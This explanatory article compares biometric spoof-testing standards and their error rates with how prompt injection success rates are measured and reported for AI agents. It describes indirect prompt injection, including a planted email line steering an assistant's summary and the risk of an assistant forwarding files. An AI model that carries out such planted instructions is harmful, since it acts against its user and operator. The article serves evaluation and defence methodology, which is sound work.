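# Biometric spoof testing as a model for reporting prompt injection success rates

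## What do spoof tests and prompt injection tests measure?

Biometric spoof tests measure how often a face, fingerprint or voice recognition system accepts fakes, such as printed photographs and moulded fingers. Laboratories run these tests under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, and certification schemes use the results to pass or fail products. Prompt injection tests, which are newer, measure how often an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries out instructions that testers have planted in text it will read, such as an email or a web page. Both kinds of test produce a percentage of successful attacks, but biometric testing has far more agreed rules about which fakes testers use and how good the fakes are. This makes it a candidate model for prompt injection testing.

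### How a biometric system decides

A phone that unlocks to its owner's face performs biometric verification, which means it checks a claim that the person in front of the sensor is one particular person. During enrolment, the owner shows the phone their face and the phone stores a biometric reference, either an image or a set of measurements taken from one. At each later unlock, the phone captures a new sample and compares it with the reference. A password is right or wrong, but no two biometric samples are identical, as the World Bank explains in its primer on identification systems. The comparison therefore produces a similarity score, and the phone unlocks if the score reaches a threshold chosen beforehand.

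At any threshold, the system will make two kinds of mistake. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, counting only attempts in which they use their own face or finger and don't try to deceive it. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of attempts by the rightful user that it wrongly rejects. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and a tester records 10,000 attempts by other people and 1,000 by rightful users.

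| Threshold | Other people accepted | FAR | Rightful users rejected | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 of 10,000 | 5% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| 70 | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |

Only the threshold changes between the rows. A manufacturer that advertised the FAR from the bottom row and the FRR from the top row would be claiming a combination that the system doesn't achieve at any single threshold, so an honest report gives both rates at the same setting. The best setting depends on the use. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations in *How do we process biometric data fairly?* to choose a threshold based on how a wrong decision could affect someone, and not to assume that the default suits them.

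### Why the false accept rate misses attackers

A FAR of 0.1% means that a stranger who picks up the phone and looks at it will get in one time in a thousand. This is a narrow measure of security because it does not cover strangers who have prepared an attack.

Laboratories measure FAR without anyone posing as somebody else. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the procedure used by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology. Each volunteer enrols and then verifies as themselves, and software later compares every volunteer's stored samples with everyone else's references. FAR is the percentage of these comparisons that end in acceptance. A test with 245 faces, the minimum for the stricter levels, contains 29,890 pairs of different people. In a note to the requirements, the FIDO Alliance says that FAR "does not provide any information" on how a product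 would behave under a dedicated attack. The ISO vocabulary that it reproduces has a similar warning about the old name for these comparisons, "impostor trials", because they do not accurately model how a system behaves when real impostors try to use it.

*Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018) likewise explains that FAR and FRR, both borrowed from machine learning, measure how well a system handles random inputs but not how well it resists an active attacker. Google therefore added two measures to Android. The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) measures how often a system accepts a fake made from a genuine recording or image of the owner, and the imposter acceptance rate measures how often it accepts someone mimicking the owner, for instance by copying their voice.

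A manufacturer can't stop good fakes simply by raising the threshold, because they copy the features that the comparison uses and so score like the owner rather than like a stranger. To continue the invented example, suppose the phone's only defence is its threshold, and a tester holds up 100 good photographs of enrolled users. The phone might accept 99 of them at a threshold of 50, 96 at 60 and 90 at 70. Moving from 50 to 70 cuts the acceptance of strangers fifty-fold but the acceptance of photographs by only about a tenth, and the phone rejects its owner fourteen times as often. Google's instructions for testers rely on this similarity between fake and owner. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* treats a fake as invalid, along with any test that uses it, if the fake could not pass the comparison even with the anti-spoofing defence switched off.

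Android's requirements for phone makers also show the gap between the two measures. The Android Open Source Project requires a FAR below 0.002%, but allows even its strongest class of biometric to accept up to 7% of spoof and imposter attempts. A phone close to both limits complies, even though it accepts spoof and imposter attempts at about 3,500 times its FAR.

Holding up the photograph is a presentation attack, which means showing a fake or altered biometric feature to the sensor to deceive the system. Some presentation attackers want to avoid recognition, for example to avoid being matched to a watchlist, but the tests relevant here concern impersonation. The defence is presentation attack detection (PAD), the part of the system that tries to distinguish a live person from a fake. A face system might check for blinking, or for the depth that a sheet of paper lacks. PAD also makes mistakes,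 and when it classifies a live owner as a fake, the owner experiences another false reject. Biometrics specialists also use the term "injection attack", unrelated to prompt injection, for an attack that bypasses the camera and feeds a video straight into the software.

### How prompt injection works

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and take actions for its user, such as reading mail, querying a database, editing files or sending messages. The model chooses each action by processing text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched. According to Shaw's *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), all of this text reaches the model in a single stream, and nothing in the structure of the system separates an email's contents from the user's instructions.

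In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in the model's input that make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, such as when a customer tries to persuade a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model fetches, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system.

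A user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to end its summary with the name of a fruit. If the summary ends in "mango", the stranger has steered the assistant without a password or an account. Adding the word is harmless, but the same method could cause an assistant with permission to forward files to forward one.

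Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a web form field meant for something like a customer's name. Software engineers largely solved that problem by making databases treat such input only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix does not work for language models, because they only predict the next fragment of text from the text so far and have no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises builders to make it less likely and limit the damage. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, a substantial fraction of attacks compromised the agent, and greater capability alone did not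 make models resistant.

If David C is right, an agent is much like a face sensor in that no one can certify it as immune, so it is more useful for a buyer to know how often attacks succeed and what sort of attacker was behind them. An innocent newsletter containing the line "please reply to everyone by Friday" is a rough counterpart to the zero-effort stranger if the agent reads the line and obeys it. Counting such accidents would reveal something about the agent's reliability but, as with FAR, very little about its resistance to a deliberate attacker.

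### What an attack success rate counts

Testers measure prompt injection with staged scenarios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a common design in a study it published in January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Each scenario has a user task, which is legitimate, and an injection task, which the attacker wants done. The tester places the injection in data that the agent will meet while working on the user task. If the agent completes the injection task, the attack has succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) over a set of scenarios is then:

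ASR = (scenarios in which the attacker's goal is reached ÷ attack scenarios run) × 100%

If testers tried the fruit message on 200 mailboxes and found a fruit at the end of 30 summaries, the ASR would be 15%.

That is as simple as FAR, but testers must choose what counts as a success and what counts as an attack. Shaw re-scored the records of 258 attack runs under two definitions of success. The first counted any run in which the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. The second also checked what the agent did with the tool, such as the address to which it sent an email. The ASR was 21.7% under the first definition and 1.2% under the second, or about 56 runs against 3. The rates differ because users often need the same tool as the attacker, so the first definition can count an attack as successful when the agent ignores the injection and sends the email its user asked for. In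 the benchmark Shaw audited, 39 of 43 injections never reached the agent but were still counted as attacks. The equivalent in spoof testing would be counting a photograph that nobody held up to the camera. Shaw's paper is a single-author preprint about one benchmark, so the eighteen-fold gap shows what can go wrong but is not an estimate of how often it does.

Tests can also set stricter conditions for success. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack met a concealment condition. Participants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. Without the concealment condition, the success rate would have been the same or higher. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that some benchmarks measure partial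 progress towards the attacker's goal separately from its completion, so one set of runs yields two success rates.

The denominator needs the same care. The competition's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, while other tests report the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The two can differ widely because language models do not respond identically each time. When CAISI tried each of five injection tasks once, the average ASR was 57%; when it allowed 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. The model dates from October 2024 and the percentages are out of date, but repetition affects other models too. An ASR is very hard to interpret without its definition of success and its unit of counting.

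### The five parts of the biometric model

Biometric testers have had to settle similar questions, and they arrived at a report format with five parts, all of which are in the FIDO Alliance requirements.

1. A named kind of attack. The report identifies the attack species, meaning all the fakes made by one recipe, which differ only in whose face or finger they copy. Printed photographs are one species and 3D-printed masks another. A FIDO laboratory tests fourteen.

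2. A stated attacker effort. Some fakes need a home printer and others need skill, time and a good source image. FIDO sorts its fourteen species into two levels on this basis, six in the easier and eight in the harder, so that a reader can tell what sort of attacker the result is about.

3. A rate for each kind. The laboratory documents the attack acceptance rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attacks that the complete system accepts, species by species, and every species must stay within the limit. An average can hide the one fake that works. CAISI found the same with agents: behind its 57% lay some injection tasks that succeeded far more often and others that rarely did, and the harm at stake differed as much as the rates.

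4. The error rate for honest users at the same setting. A phone that never unlocks rejects every fake, and an agent that refuses all work cannot do an attacker's bidding. FIDO therefore fixes the threshold for the whole test, so that FRR, FAR and the attack rates all describe one product. The trade-off is real for agents as well. When Shaw added a second model to vet each action of a current frontier model, the share of ordinary tasks that failed rose to 11.5% and security did not improve, though with 43 attack scenarios the test was too small to detect modest gains.

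5. A pass mark checked by an independent laboratory. The manufacturer supplies the product and sets its threshold, but a laboratory that FIDO has accredited runs the attacks, and FIDO issues the certificate. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* contrasts this with the evaluations that US government agencies run for their own purposes, which measure many of the same things and end without a certificate.

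## How does ISO/IEC 30107-3 turn spoof attacks into reported rates?

FIDO's report format shares terms such as attack species and IAPAR with ISO/IEC 30107-3, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The current edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2023), replaced the 2017 edition. The Czech national edition, ISO/IEC (2024), contains the same English text.

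The standard covers how laboratories plan, run and report spoof tests, but it has no pass mark, so an evaluation can conform to it even if the product accepts every fake. Certification schemes add the limits that products must meet. The standard also covers only attacks at the sensor, not attacks that bypass it.

### Instruments, species and series

A presentation attack instrument is whatever the attacker shows to the sensor. Most are fakes, but altered fingerprints and parts of dead bodies also count under the basic vocabulary defined in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023).

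Within an attack species, testers group instruments into series, each made by one recipe from the same person's feature. In ISO/IEC's example, fake fingerprints that share a method and materials but have different ridge patterns form a species, and those that also share a ridge pattern form a series. If a laboratory makes five silicone copies of one finger from each of 20 volunteers, it has one species with 20 series and 100 instruments. Repeating the work in gelatine adds a second species.

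The two groupings help a laboratory find out why a fake works. If copies of all 20 fingers get through at similar rates, the recipe is probably the reason, but if only one finger's copies get through, the cause may be that volunteer's skin or one unusually good mould. ISO/IEC therefore requires laboratories to report successes and failures by species, by series and by the person copied, as well as in total.

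Laboratories must also report who supplied the finger, who made the fake and who presented it, since these may be different people. In a full-system impersonation test, the presenter must not be enrolled in the system, because the sensor might read their real finger beneath the fake.

### Three levels of evaluation

A fake must pass up to three checks to impersonate someone. The PAD must classify it as a live person, the captured sample must be good enough to use, and the sample must match the victim's reference. ISO/IEC 30107-3 distinguishes three levels of evaluation, depending on how much of this process the laboratory tests and can observe.

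An evaluation of the PAD subsystem tests only the anti-spoofing check. It requires a product that outputs the check's result, such as a fingerprint reader that logs a PAD score for each finger. An evaluation of the data capture subsystem tests the sensor and its checks together as a black box. If an iris camera captures nothing from a printed eye, the laboratory can't tell whether the camera detected a fake or rejected a poor image, so it records only how often the camera acquired a usable sample. A full-system evaluation adds the comparison with the reference and measures whether the attacker gets in.

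The same fakes can produce different rates at different levels. Suppose a laboratory presents 200 photographs to a phone, the PAD misses 12 of them, and 3 of those 12 then fail the comparison. The PAD misses 6% of the photographs, but the full system accepts 4.5%. A manufacturer could honestly quote either figure if it named the level. An AI agent with a separate filter that scans incoming text for injections also has two rates, the share of injections that the filter misses and the share that the whole agent carries out.

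### The rates for one species

For the PAD subsystem, the measure of missed attacks is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the formula for one species, which amounts to:

APCER = 1 − (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₙ) ÷ N

N is the number of attack presentations of that species. Res is 1 for each presentation that the PAD classifies as an attack and 0 for each that it classifies as genuine. In the example above, the PAD classifies 188 of the 200 photographs as attacks, so the APCER is 1 − 188 ÷ 200, or 6%.

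The matching error for honest users is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine presentations that the PAD takes for attacks:

BPCER = (Res₁ + Res₂ + … + Resₘ) ÷ M

Here M is the number of genuine presentations. If the PAD flags 15 of 1,000 genuine attempts as attacks, the BPCER is 1.5%. The survey describes BPCER as the rate of correctly classified live fingerprints, but its formula calculates the rate of misclassified ones.

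For the full system, the laboratory reports IAPAR, which is short for impostor attack presentation accept rate:

IAPAR = (attacks of one species that the system accepts ÷ attacks of that species) × 100%

For the photographs it is 9 ÷ 200, or 4.5%.

The laboratory still has to decide what counts as one presentation. The ISO/IEC definition allows either a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts, and the two can give very different rates. If a fake has an independent 7% chance of success at each attempt and the phone allows five attempts, the attacker has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of getting in at least once. CAISI's success rate rose in the same way when it repeated its injections.

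Sensors sometimes don't react to a fake. If the phone reacted to only 120 of the 200 photographs and its PAD missed 12, the APCER would be 6% if calculated over all the photographs, or 10% over only those that produced a reaction. ISO/IEC requires the laboratory to define a non-response (for example, no image within five seconds), state when one counts towards the error rate, and report the non-response rate for each species. A non-response column in prompt injection reports would have shown that 39 injections in the benchmark Shaw audited never reached the agent.

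### Attack errors and honest-user errors at one threshold

A PAD that produces a score has its own threshold, with the same kind of trade-off as the comparison threshold. APCER and BPCER therefore mean little without each other, and the standard requires both.

A laboratory can compare two PADs fairly by fixing one error rate and reporting the other. BPCER20 is the BPCER at the threshold where the APCER is 5%, or one missed attack in 20. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) reports it alongside BPCER10, for which the APCER is 10%. A laboratory can also plot one error rate against the other across all thresholds.

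A laboratory may not merge the two errors into an average. A PAD that misses no attacks and flags 10% of owners has the same 5% average error as one that misses 10% of attacks and flags no owners, but few buyers would consider the two equally good. Researchers still publish such averages. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) takes the attack error from the most successful species but then averages it with the BPCER as a summary. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake irises, includes the average for comparison with earlier work, while noting that the 2017 edition of the standard had already deprecated it.

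For the full system, ISO/IEC itself combines the two kinds of error. The 2023 edition introduced the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR, with both measured at the same threshold

ISO/IEC illustrates the need for RIAPAR with a badly set threshold. The IAPAR is 0%, which looks excellent, but the FRR is 65%, so the RIAPAR is 65%. At a threshold with a more acceptable FRR of 1%, the IAPAR is 41% and the RIAPAR is 42%. In another example, an optimised threshold gives an IAPAR of 3%, an FRR of 4% and a RIAPAR of 7%.

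*Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks* credits RIAPAR to Scherhag and colleagues and writes it in a form that is easier to interpret, as 1 plus the share of attacks accepted minus the share of genuine attempts accepted. If a system accepts attacks as often as genuine attempts, its RIAPAR is 100%, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold | Photographs accepted (IAPAR) | Owners rejected (FRR) | RIAPAR |
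|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 60 | 96% | 2% | 98% |
| 70 | 90% | 7% | 97% |

The RIAPAR barely changes because the phone hardly distinguishes a photograph from its owner at any setting. Suppose the manufacturer adds a PAD that catches 95% of photographs and wrongly flags 1% of owners. If the PAD and the comparison make errors independently, then at a threshold of 60 the IAPAR drops to 4.8%, the FRR rises to about 3%, and the RIAPAR falls to about 7.8%.

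RIAPAR adds IAPAR and FRR, so like an average, it can hide differences between systems. An IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1% give the same 42% as the reverse. RIAPAR also gives wrongly rejecting an owner the same weight as accepting an attacker, which suits few applications. The standard reduces the problem by also requiring IAPAR and FRR to be reported, so readers can always see both rates.

### Why the worst species matters most

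A laboratory that tests several species has to summarise them somehow, and an average can rank products in the wrong order. ISO/IEC gives an example with two systems and ten species. System 1 detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth. System 2 detects 85% of the fakes of every species. With 100 presentations of each species, the results are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
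| Missed attacks, species 1 to 9 | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Missed attacks, species 10 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Average error | 10% | 15% |
| Worst-species error | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. No species gives an attacker more than a 15% chance against System 2. ISO/IEC therefore considers System 1 worse in a security analysis.

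An average also depends on which species the laboratory includes. Adding ten more species that System 1 always detects would halve its average error to 5%, although the original tenth species would still work every time. The worst-species error can't fall when species are added, but it can if one is left out. A laboratory that hadn't thought of the tenth species would have reported an error of 0% for System 1.

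Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2020), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers*, reach the same rule through game theory. In their model the defender chooses a detector first, and the attacker then chooses the species with the highest expected payoff:

payoff = r × (1 − p) − f × p − c

Here r is the reward for success, p the probability of detection, f the cost of failure and c the cost of the attack. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 1,000 and failure costs 200. If a photograph costs 10 and the system detects it 90% of the time, its payoff is 100 − 180 − 10, or −90. If a mask costs 300 and the system detects it half the time, its payoff is 500 − 100 − 300, or 100, so a rational attacker buys the mask.

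Khodabakhsh and Akhtar then ignore cost differences between attacks within the attacker's budget, so only the probability of detection matters. The attacker always picks the species that the system detects least often, so a developer gains nothing by improving average detection unless detection of that species also improves. The argument assumes that attackers know the detection rates, which Khodabakhsh and Akhtar think attackers can learn by trial and error and from one another. ISO/IEC accepts that not all attackers will know them. Attackers who know less than the laboratory, and who choose fakes at random or because they are easy to make, should succeed less often than the worst-species rate suggests.

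Cost can't always be ignored either. If the mask in the example cost 500, neither attack would pay. It would also be odd to fail a cheap door lock because of a fake that only a well-funded team could make. ISO/IEC deals with this by restricting the comparison to species within a given attack potential, which laboratories score from factors such as time, expertise and equipment:

APCER at a given attack potential = the highest APCER of any species at or below that potential

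IAPAR at a given attack potential is the corresponding figure for the full system. In the two-system example, suppose that only a skilled attacker can make the tenth species. System 1's worst-species error is then 0% against less skilled attackers, making it the better choice, but 100% against skilled attackers, making it the worse one. Neither system's detection rates change, so a ranking is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker's skill level.

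Laboratories may omit these worst-species figures, but they must report the rate for each species, so readers can still find the worst one. Readers of prompt injection results often have only an average over many attacks, so they cannot work out the rate for the most successful attack.

### How spoof testing differs from accuracy testing

ISO/IEC lists five ways spoof testing differs from the ordinary accuracy tests that produce FAR and FRR, under the headings statistical significance, comparability, cooperation, automation and quality.

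An accuracy test samples people, so if the volunteers represent the intended users, a second group of volunteers should produce much the same error rates. Nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes, because nobody has a list of all the possible ones. A fake fingerprint can be made from any material that can hold a ridge pattern, and the material's thickness, age, moisture, temperature and mixing ratio can all affect the PAD. ISO/IEC estimates that a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations. The results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

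Even for the species that a laboratory does test, the samples are often small. If 100 presentations of a species all fail, its true success rate could still be 3%, since a species with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in about one test in 20. Chance also affects the worst-species figure. If System 2's true miss rate is 15% for every species, the worst of the ten will typically show a rate of about 20% in a test with 100 presentations of each. Repeating presentations of the same fake doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty depends on how many fakes and people the laboratory uses. A laboratory learns less about a recipe from 100 presentations of one good mould than from ten presentations of each of ten moulds.

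Products are also harder to compare. Accuracy testers can rank several systems by their errors on the same samples, but in spoof testing the ranking may change with the application, as it does for Systems 1 and 2 when an attacker can use the tenth species.

Accuracy tests rely on cooperative volunteers. When a volunteer places a finger badly, the cause is inexperience, and a large group of deliberately uncooperative volunteers would make the results almost useless. A spoof test, however, has to include people who look for weaknesses and exploit them, as attackers do. Its results therefore depend partly on those people's experience, which ISO/IEC notes can change success rates dramatically.

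PAD testing often can't be automated. Someone testing recognition accuracy can store thousands of face images and run each new algorithm on them. But a PAD may rely on extra sensors, such as those for depth or skin properties, and a stored image contains none of their signals. Even slight changes to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, so people have to present the fakes again. PAD algorithms that work from images alone are an exception, and the LivDet fingerprint competitions have tested such algorithms on collected samples.

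In accuracy tests, poor samples produce more errors, so testers can use a quality score to predict performance. Quality works differently in spoof tests, because a fake may produce a cleaner sample than a real finger does. If a security evaluation has no model of the attacker's skill, ISO/IEC considers it reasonable to assume the best fakes that anyone could make from each recipe. This assumption gives a minimum detection rate for the species tested and reduces the number of tests, but the laboratory then has to judge how much effort it takes to make such good fakes.

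### What a reported rate means

ISO/IEC concludes from these differences that an attack error rate above 0% proves only that the attack can succeed. Another tester might get a higher or lower rate with the same species, and practice in choosing materials and presenting the fake could raise it. Rates from similar tests are not necessarily comparable, and one laboratory may not be able to reproduce another's.

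The recommended procedure gives the tester even more influence. ISO/IEC describes a two-phase test in which the laboratory tries a range of fakes, then extensively tests those that got through. A fake counts as successful if the error rate in the second phase exceeds the laboratory's chosen limit. The strictest limit is 0%, at which a fake needs only one success in each phase. When a fake stays within the limit, the laboratory should still try to improve the recipe or the way it presents the fake. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that teams that spend longer refining their fakes will usually report higher rates.

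An IAPAR of 7% for silicone fingers means that one team got in 7 times in 100, with its own fakes, against one configuration of the product. It doesn't mean that 7% of attackers with silicone fingers will get in, since a better team might reach 40%. The result does show that the attack is possible for anyone with that team's skill and equipment. A result of 0% is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team failed in a limited number of attempts.

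In some evaluations, one spoof that works reliably is enough to fail a product, however good its detection rates. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, a biometric system must first show adequate detection rates in a functional test. The evaluators then try to build what ISO/IEC calls a "golden fake", a spoof that gets through reliably. If they succeed within the attack potential set for the evaluation, the product fails.

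ISO/IEC prefers the worst-species figure partly because attackers may bring untested fakes, against which the highest observed rate is a safer guide than the average. But that rate doesn't estimate how often untested fakes will succeed, since a new material may beat a PAD that has stopped everything so far. Elsewhere in the standard, ISO/IEC warns that a PAD's reported performance contains no information about untested attacks.

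Khodabakhsh and Akhtar propose a rough substitute. A developer trains the detector without one known species, measures how often it detects that species, and repeats this for each of the others. The lowest detection rate serves as a guess for unknown species. This requires retraining the detector each time, so a laboratory with only the finished product can't do it. The guess is also less reliable the less future fakes resemble known ones.

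Comparing two rates is most informative when little besides the tested system changes. If the same team presents the same silicone fingers to two versions of a phone and the IAPAR falls from 30% to 3%, the second version is very probably better against that species. Comparing a 30% from one laboratory with a 3% from another is much riskier, because the difference may come from the moulds or from the people presenting the fingers.

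For this reason ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires a laboratory to report, alongside the percentages, how it made the fakes, how much skill and time they took, whether it tailored them to the system, how many it made from each person, and how experienced the presenters were. It must also describe the product's configuration and how much the testers knew about its defences. Much of this information would also help an attacker, so the standard allows laboratories to redact or generalise the sensitive parts in public summaries. A buyer who sees only the summary may therefore get the rate without the details needed to interpret it.

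## How is a spoof attacker's effort graded?

A worst-species rate covers only the attacks that the laboratory considers within a given attacker's reach. Evaluators decide which attacks those are by estimating attack potential, a graded measure of the knowledge, skill, resources and motivation an attack requires. ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover overall vulnerability assessment, so the detailed scoring method comes from Common Criteria, the framework under which a single "golden fake" can fail a product. FIDO and commercial laboratories use simpler levels.

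### Points for devising and repeating an attack

Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack on five factors: the time, expertise and equipment it requires, how much access it needs to the target of evaluation (the exact product, version and configuration under test), and how much knowledge of that target it needs. Each rating carries points, which add up to a score for the attack's difficulty. A product reaches a given level of resistance if it withstands every attack up to a certain score. A successful attack with a low score is the worst result for a manufacturer because almost anyone could carry it out.

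*Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014), a report from the EU-funded BEAT project, scores an attack in two separate phases, an approach borrowed from smart card testing. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it against a product in use, possibly by a different attacker who follows the first one's instructions. The report separates them because an attack may take extensive research to discover but very little time to repeat once somebody has published the method, and a single score would not show that difference. If someone tries 40 silicone mixtures before one fools a fingerprint sensor, those trials count as identification, while using the successful mixture to copy another victim's finger counts as exploitation.

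Tekampe and colleagues also count a fake's reliability as part of the attacker's effort. For exploitation, they rate access as easy if the fake works within about one to three tries, medium if it needs five to ten, and difficult if it needs more than 50. A fake that succeeds once in 60 presentations has a low IAPAR and a higher attack potential, so the rate and the grade are not fully independent.

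One attack can have several valid scores. A layman might need a long time to make a fake finger that a proficient attacker could make in a day. Tekampe and colleagues tell evaluators to score every useful combination and keep the lowest total, since attackers look for the easiest route.

### The European point table

ISO/IEC 19989, the standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, adapts this method to spoofing. Unlike a smart card attacker, a spoof attacker needs a copy of the victim's face, finger or voice, so the biometric version also scores how hard that copy is to obtain.

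*European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), follows ISO/IEC 19989 and includes a full table of points. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for identification and the second for exploitation. Days are working days.

| Factor | Ratings and points |
|---|---|
| Time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under 3 days 2/4; under 7 days 3/6; under 25 days 6/8; over 25 days 10/10 |
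| Expertise | layman 0/0; skilled 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Equipment | standard 0/0; specialised 2/4; bespoke 4/6; multiple bespoke 6/10 |
| Access to the product | easy 0/0; moderate 2/2; difficult 4/4 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | not needed or easy 0/0; moderate 4/4; difficult 8/8 |
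| Scrutiny during the attack | none 0/0; overseen 2/3 |

Access to biometric data counts as easy if the attacker can collect it without contact, for example by finding a face photograph on a social network. It counts as moderate if the attacker needs several captures and probably has to meet the victim, and difficult if the capture requires special equipment and the victim's full cooperation. The hardest rating adds 16 points over the two phases, and only time can add more, up to 20.

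A day of exploitation scores three points, while a day of identification scores one. CEN doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that an attacker devises an attack once but has to repeat the exploitation for every victim.

Evaluators can also mark some factors "not practical", which overrides the total. They do this when only a powerful organisation such as an intelligence agency could carry out the attack, or when a guard stands close enough to check each person's fingers. The draft lists an eighth factor, replicability, but the committee had not decided how many points to give it.

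The total determines the grade. CEN links each grade to AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria scale for vulnerability analysis, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Total points | Grade | Highest AVA_VAN level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | No rating | none |
| 10 to 19 | Basic | 1 |
| 20 to 29 | Enhanced Basic | 2 |
| 30 to 39 | Moderate/Substantial | 3 |
| 40 or more | High | 4 or 5 |

### Scoring a photograph and a mask

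Suppose two attacks succeed against the same phone. In the first, a thief with no special skills finds the owner's photograph online and spends part of a day trying different prints. Repeating the attack on someone else takes less than an hour.

In the second attack, an expert spends three weeks developing a custom silicone mask, using specialised equipment and photographs taken from several angles while meeting the victim. A skilled person who follows the expert's instructions can then make a mask of another victim in just under a week. The points are:

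| Factor | Photograph | Points | Mask | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under a day, then under an hour | 1 + 0 | under 25 days, then under 7 | 6 + 6 |
| Expertise | layman | 0 + 0 | expert, then skilled | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the phone | public | 0 + 0 | public | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | standard | 0 + 0 | specialised | 2 + 4 |
| Access to the phone | easy | 0 + 0 | easy | 0 + 0 |
| Access to the victim's face | easy | 0 + 0 | moderate | 4 + 4 |
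| Scrutiny | none | 0 + 0 | none | 0 + 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **33** |

The photograph has no rating, so a phone that accepts it meets none of the AVA_VAN levels. The photograph would still have no rating if each repetition took most of a day and a remote operator watched every attempt, because its total would be only 9. The mask is rated Moderate/Substantial, so the phone could meet AVA_VAN level 3 if no easier attack succeeded.

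Even these simple cases require a judgement about access. CEN defines access during exploitation as easy if there is no limit on tries, and as moderate if the attacker has to tune the attack or work with the limit switched off. A phone that allows five tries and accepts the fake on the second fits neither definition. The table lists access in this case as easy because the limit doesn't hinder the attacker.

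An evaluator can use the grade to decide whether a successful attack counts. In a companion draft on attacks that bypass the camera, CEN tells evaluators to disregard attacks they grade above the level of the evaluation. Under that rule, a product seeking only a Basic result would not fail because of the mask.

The draft on biometric products allows two kinds of pass mark, one based on an error rate and the other on the grades of successful attacks. Under the second kind, an attack counts as a vulnerability once it has got past the product twice, first to identify the vulnerability and then to exploit it. A product could therefore fail because of a fake that works in only 2 of 200 presentations, a success rate of 1%.

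Some Common Criteria evaluations of phones don't test spoofs. The Biometric Security iTC, which writes the tests for biometric unlocking, made spoof detection optional in December 2019, according to the revision history in its *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021).

### FIDO's three levels

FIDO's levels use the same factors as BEAT but without the points. The FIDO Alliance assumes that an attacker can easily buy the product and will use only public information about it, so it drops access and knowledge. It also ignores the difference between identification and exploitation. Four factors remain:

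| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a day | up to a week | over a week |
| Expertise | layman | proficient | one or more experts |
| Equipment | standard | standard or specialised | specialised or bespoke |
| Source of biometric data | easy: a social media photo, a fingerprint left on the device | moderate: a video or high-quality photo, a stolen fingerprint image | difficult: 3D information about the face or finger |
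| Face examples | printed photo, photo on a phone screen | paper mask, video on a screen | silicone or theatrical mask, 3D-printed face |
| Fingerprint examples | printed copy of a fingerprint | gelatine or silicone cast | finger made on an expensive 3D printer |

An attack belongs to Level B if at least one factor meets the Level B description, and the same rule applies to Level C. For example, showing a video on a tablet takes no more skill than showing a photograph, but FIDO puts it in Level B because a video of the victim is harder to obtain.

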